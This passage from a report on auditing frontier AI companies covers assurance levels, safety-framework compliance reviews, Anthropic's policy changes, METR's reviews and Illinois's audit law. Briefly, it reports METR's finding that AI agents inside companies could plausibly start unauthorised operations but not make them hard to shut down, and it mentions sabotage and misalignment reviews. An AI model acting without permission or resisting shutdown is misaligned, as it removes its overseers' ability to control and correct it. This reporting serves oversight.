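METR (2026) also reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

### From models to companies: the AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review among the first examples of the lowest of its four audit grades. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on safety and security auditing. The co-authors include Anderljung and three other GovAI researchers. They also include people from METR and other organisations that might carry out such audits, which is a reason for some caution about their enthusiasm.

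Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and governance (safety culture among it) as well as their models, because an accurate assessment of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. The company may use a riskier model internally than the well-guarded chatbot it offers the public. It may change a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still cause harm as part of a larger automated system, and thieves may be able to reach the weights even if the public service is secure.

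The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
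| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of models' workings, decision records, staff across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, processes and relevant staff, internal safety communications | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
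| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and they want the companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

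At AAL-2, auditors begin interviewing staff about how decisions are really made, but they assess safety culture across the company only at AAL-3. Much of the difficulty of AAL-3 is technical, such as tracking every large training run. A company could let auditors talk to more of its staff before solving these technical problems.

Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that *Frontier AI Auditing* conflates two kinds of work, generating facts and analysing evidence, which may need different skills and different organisations. Brundage and colleagues partly meet this objection by letting a lead auditor hire specialists. For example, in a study of safety culture, one group might survey employees and another might interpret the answers.

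They also disagree about missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Buck recognizes that companies otherwise gain by hiding bad news, but notes that when the ratings project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible.

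METR has since tried assessing companies rather than single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR calls periodic assessments of this kind much more promising for such risks than checking one model at release.

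The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without METR telling the public. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting safety comparisons between companies, which a public rating would need.

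## Reviews of whether companies keep their safety frameworks, 2025 and 2026

A company's safety framework gives outsiders something fairly definite to check. By May 2025 twelve companies had published one, but outsiders and many of a company's own employees could rarely tell whether it was following its framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that companies bring in an independent party to check whether they were following theirs. GovAI led the work, and the 14 authors included Miles Brundage and people from METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

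### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, as the company carries it out, is good enough to contain the risks. Homewood and colleagues deal only with compliance.

A company can keep every promise and still be dangerous if it promises very little, and it can break a promise without doing much harm. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes gives a likely example of a harmless breach. In October 2024 the company checked its own record and found several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic said the extra days had made the tests better, and it changed the policy to allow six months between rounds. The change may well have been sensible, but it means that a company can end non-compliance by relaxing the rule, and someone who reviews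 only compliance would have no grounds to object.

Vague wording causes similar trouble. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, so it could comply without seeking any. Homewood and colleagues want companies to instead use if-then commitments, which name the condition that triggers an action. They also suggest that reviewers list any commitments too vague to check.

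### Six questions and three packages

The proposal covers six design questions and groups possible answers into three packages, which companies can mix.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accountancy firm | A Big Four firm and a model evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What evidence do they see? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
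| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short set of controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result, key stakeholders a summary | The public gets a summary, key stakeholders the detailed results |
| What if the company falls short? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
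| When? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for reputation, handling secrets and experience of compliance reviews, but say they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review, so the more ambitious package pairs the two. The key stakeholders are business customers, industry bodies and relevant parts of government.

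Even the comprehensive package leaves the company a lot of control. The company decides beforehand which areas are key and which actions it would delay, and it may act only on the findings it agrees with. The authors also discuss delaying launches until a company complies in every area, but none of the packages includes this.

### Five controls and a score

A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that a reviewer can test for. The company or a firm it hires turns each commitment into objectives, the outcomes that must hold if the company is keeping the commitment. It then finds or designs controls for each objective and puts them in place. During the review, the reviewer tests a random selection of the controls.

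Homewood and colleagues give an example, with invented results shown below. The objective is that a model's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, stays accurate after release. They list five controls, each marked yes or no.

| Control | Invented result | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two named team members monitor the safety case | Yes | Whether they have the time and standing to reopen it |
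| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | Yes | Whether engineers use it when the evidence is unclear |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Yes | Whether worrying feedback reaches the two monitors |
| The company reviews its threat models every quarter | No | Whether the missing review would have changed anything |
| Staff meet to check the safety case after each release | Yes | Whether anyone there feels able to say it no longer holds |

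This imaginary company scores four out of five, or 80%. The score would show that four arrangements were in place when the reviewer looked and that one wasn't, so managers would know what to fix. The safety case could still be inaccurate. The five controls might be the wrong ones, and an adequacy review would have to judge whether they are enough to achieve the objective. The score also counts them equally, although the quarterly review might matter more than the other four together. If the reviewer tested only three of the five at random, there would be a 40% chance of missing the failure and reporting a perfect result.

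A process maturity framework grades each process on a scale instead of with a yes or no. The paper's example is a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of ability. At the lowest of five levels, the company does little or no forecasting. At the third, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. This comes closer to assessing safety culture, because the reviewer has to find out whether anyone acts on the forecasts. But it costs more, and Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only one pass mark.

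### What the evidence reveals about safety culture

The choice of evidence probably matters more for assessing safety culture than the scoring method. Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers, and the minimalist package uses only structural evidence: organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers, and interviews with senior executives. These show who is supposed to be responsible for safety and whom they report to. Homewood and colleagues say this evidence gives no insight into safety culture or the experience of staff.

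Procedural evidence includes process documents, internal reports, request tickets and emails approving decisions. A reviewer can use these to reconstruct a particular decision, and might discover, for example, that someone signed a safety approval the day after a launch. These records don't show unwritten norms, and staff may move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record.

The most direct evidence of a company's culture comes from its day-to-day work. Reviewers interview staff, chat with them informally, sit in on meetings, read message threads and watch people carry out a task from start to finish. They can compare the written procedure with what people do, and see how a team treats someone who raises a doubt.

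Technical evidence, such as test results, system logs and incident-response drills, shows whether safeguards work. It is less useful for explaining why people behave as they do. A log might show that an alert went unanswered for a week, but not whether the staff were overworked or had learned to ignore alerts.

Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of staff interviews and informal conversations as medium, the same as board minutes. They rate system logs and internal message threads as high.

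Employees may not be frank, though. They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or doubt that speaking up would change anything. They may also have money at stake. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues in which internal auditors were more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and they suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could have a similar effect. Confidentiality agreements may also deter people from talking to a reviewer, as may the risk that a record showing the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence.

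People may also behave better while a review is under way. Homewood and colleagues point out that a company could use this effect by timing reviews to coincide with model releases, when good behaviour matters most. That might make the release safer, but it would give the reviewer a less accurate picture of how the company normally behaves.

To reduce self-censorship, they propose anonymous surveys and reporting systems, private interviews, whistleblower protection, clear guidance on what employees may tell a reviewer, and bonuses for compliance with penalties for breaches. Most of these seem worth having, but anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If only two people monitor the safety case, their manager can probably guess which of them complained. The bonuses look riskier, because an employee who loses money when a reviewer finds a breach has more reason to hide it.

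Homewood and colleagues think that staff and managers may cooperate more openly if the company keeps the review confidential. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, keeps its findings about a power plant private, though the plant may announce that a review took place. Under confidentiality, reviewers may therefore get a franker account of a company's safety culture but be able to tell the public less about it.

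### Is the minimalist package worth having?

*Outsider Oversight* objects that an audit on the company's own terms is hardly a third-party audit, and this objection applies to the minimalist package. Under that package, the company picks and pays the reviewer, supplies high-level documents, schedules the review for a convenient time, and need not publish the result or act on it.

The reviewer might also have other business with the company. KPMG, for instance, has formed an alliance with Anthropic that gives more than 276,000 KPMG employees access to Claude. Homewood and colleagues recognise that reviewers want to keep large clients and advise companies to choose a reviewer that sells them no other services. They also argue that auditors have reputations to protect, but the Gujarat trial is a reason not to rely on reputation.

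Homewood and colleagues cite *Outsider Oversight* but don't answer its objection directly. They argue for a modest voluntary review on practical grounds. They believe leading companies could manage the minimalist or more ambitious package at the first attempt, then build up their capacity and move on to something more thorough. A cautious company is more likely to agree to a review if a bad result won't stop a launch or make headlines.

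This is a fair defence of the minimalist package as practice. Managers and directors might learn of lapses they hadn't known about, and the reviewer would learn how the company works. But announcing that a review took place gives outsiders almost no reason to trust the company more. The package is a first step only if the company later does more, which the package doesn't require.

### Scores for commitments

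Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised third-party compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. In December 2025 SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. G42 scored 90% for its external audit commitments, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10%.

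These figures measure whether a company's documents contain commitments. The researchers caution that they didn't assess how good the commitments were, and that a company's conduct may not match them. G42's 90% therefore doesn't mean that anyone had audited G42, let alone that it had passed an audit. Google DeepMind, which scored 10%, could still have had a great deal of outside scrutiny that its framework doesn't promise.

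The scores are still useful for comparing companies' written commitments, which were generally limited. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Outsiders would miss this if they checked only whether a company complied with the latest version of its framework.

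### Anthropic's reviews in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped an implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. It also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months and explains why it is going ahead.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version omits too much for readers to properly assess the conclusions. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said its models did not yet require such a review but it was already running pilots. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its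 own progress and decided what to redact. Williams is also a lead author of the compliance review proposal.

Anthropic later gave up a little of this control. Version 3.2 of its policy, in April, allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board, to request an external review and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone who works there. They may publish criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review, as long as they protect confidential information.

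METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive additional data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, but METR could say when it had done so. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed a public disagreement about one of its own thresholds, which the minimalist package would not have produced.

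Both reviews assessed arguments about risk, so they were closer to adequacy reviews than compliance reviews. Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to commissioning a third-party compliance review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The review is to "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one.

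Some of those procedures relate to safety culture. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full. A procedural reviewer could confirm all of this from documents, but would have to talk to junior engineers to find out whether they would risk using the reporting channel.

### The Illinois audit law

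In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of this kind. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large frontier developers to commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company whose models all stay below the computing threshold is exempt, however capable those models are.

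The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, reported on new models and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk, as the Act requires. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased models and uses outside assessors. But the Act doesn't say how low the risk must be, so the audit is mainly a compliance review.

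The developer picks and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the cuts where it can do so safely. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

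California and New York also require large developers to publish frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the state has no independent auditor to help detect violations. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

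Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, but several trade associations opposed it. NetChoice (2026), one of them, told legislators that the bill's audit requirement was impossible to meet because there were no recognised standards for auditing the safety of frontier models, no certified auditors and no established method. It added that the bill created no way to develop them. NetChoice wanted the state to remove the requirement, or at least to study whether anyone could do the audits before imposing it.

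The NYU Stern Center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for expertise. It adds that the audit is fairly modest, because the auditor checks a company against its own framework and doesn't have to decide how safe a model ought to be. The second point is stronger, since accountants already test whether organisations follow their own controls and could hire people who understand the models. But the method works only if the framework is specific, and a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to keep it vague.

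In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026), two founders of an AI assurance company, who stand to gain from the law, accept that the AI auditing profession doesn't exist yet but argue that professions often form after someone demands the measurement. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which began as a laboratory that an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894, when electrical equipment was burning down buildings and only the manufacturers vouched for it. They also cite the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which helped build the modern auditing profession. These examples are a good reply to the claim that Illinois acted too early, but they are less reassuring about how good the audits will be, since Enron's auditors belonged to the profession that the securities laws helped build.

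In the audit report, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor can confirm the designation from an organisation chart, but would need to know whether those people had ever tried to delay a launch, and if so, what happened, to judge whether they are empowered.
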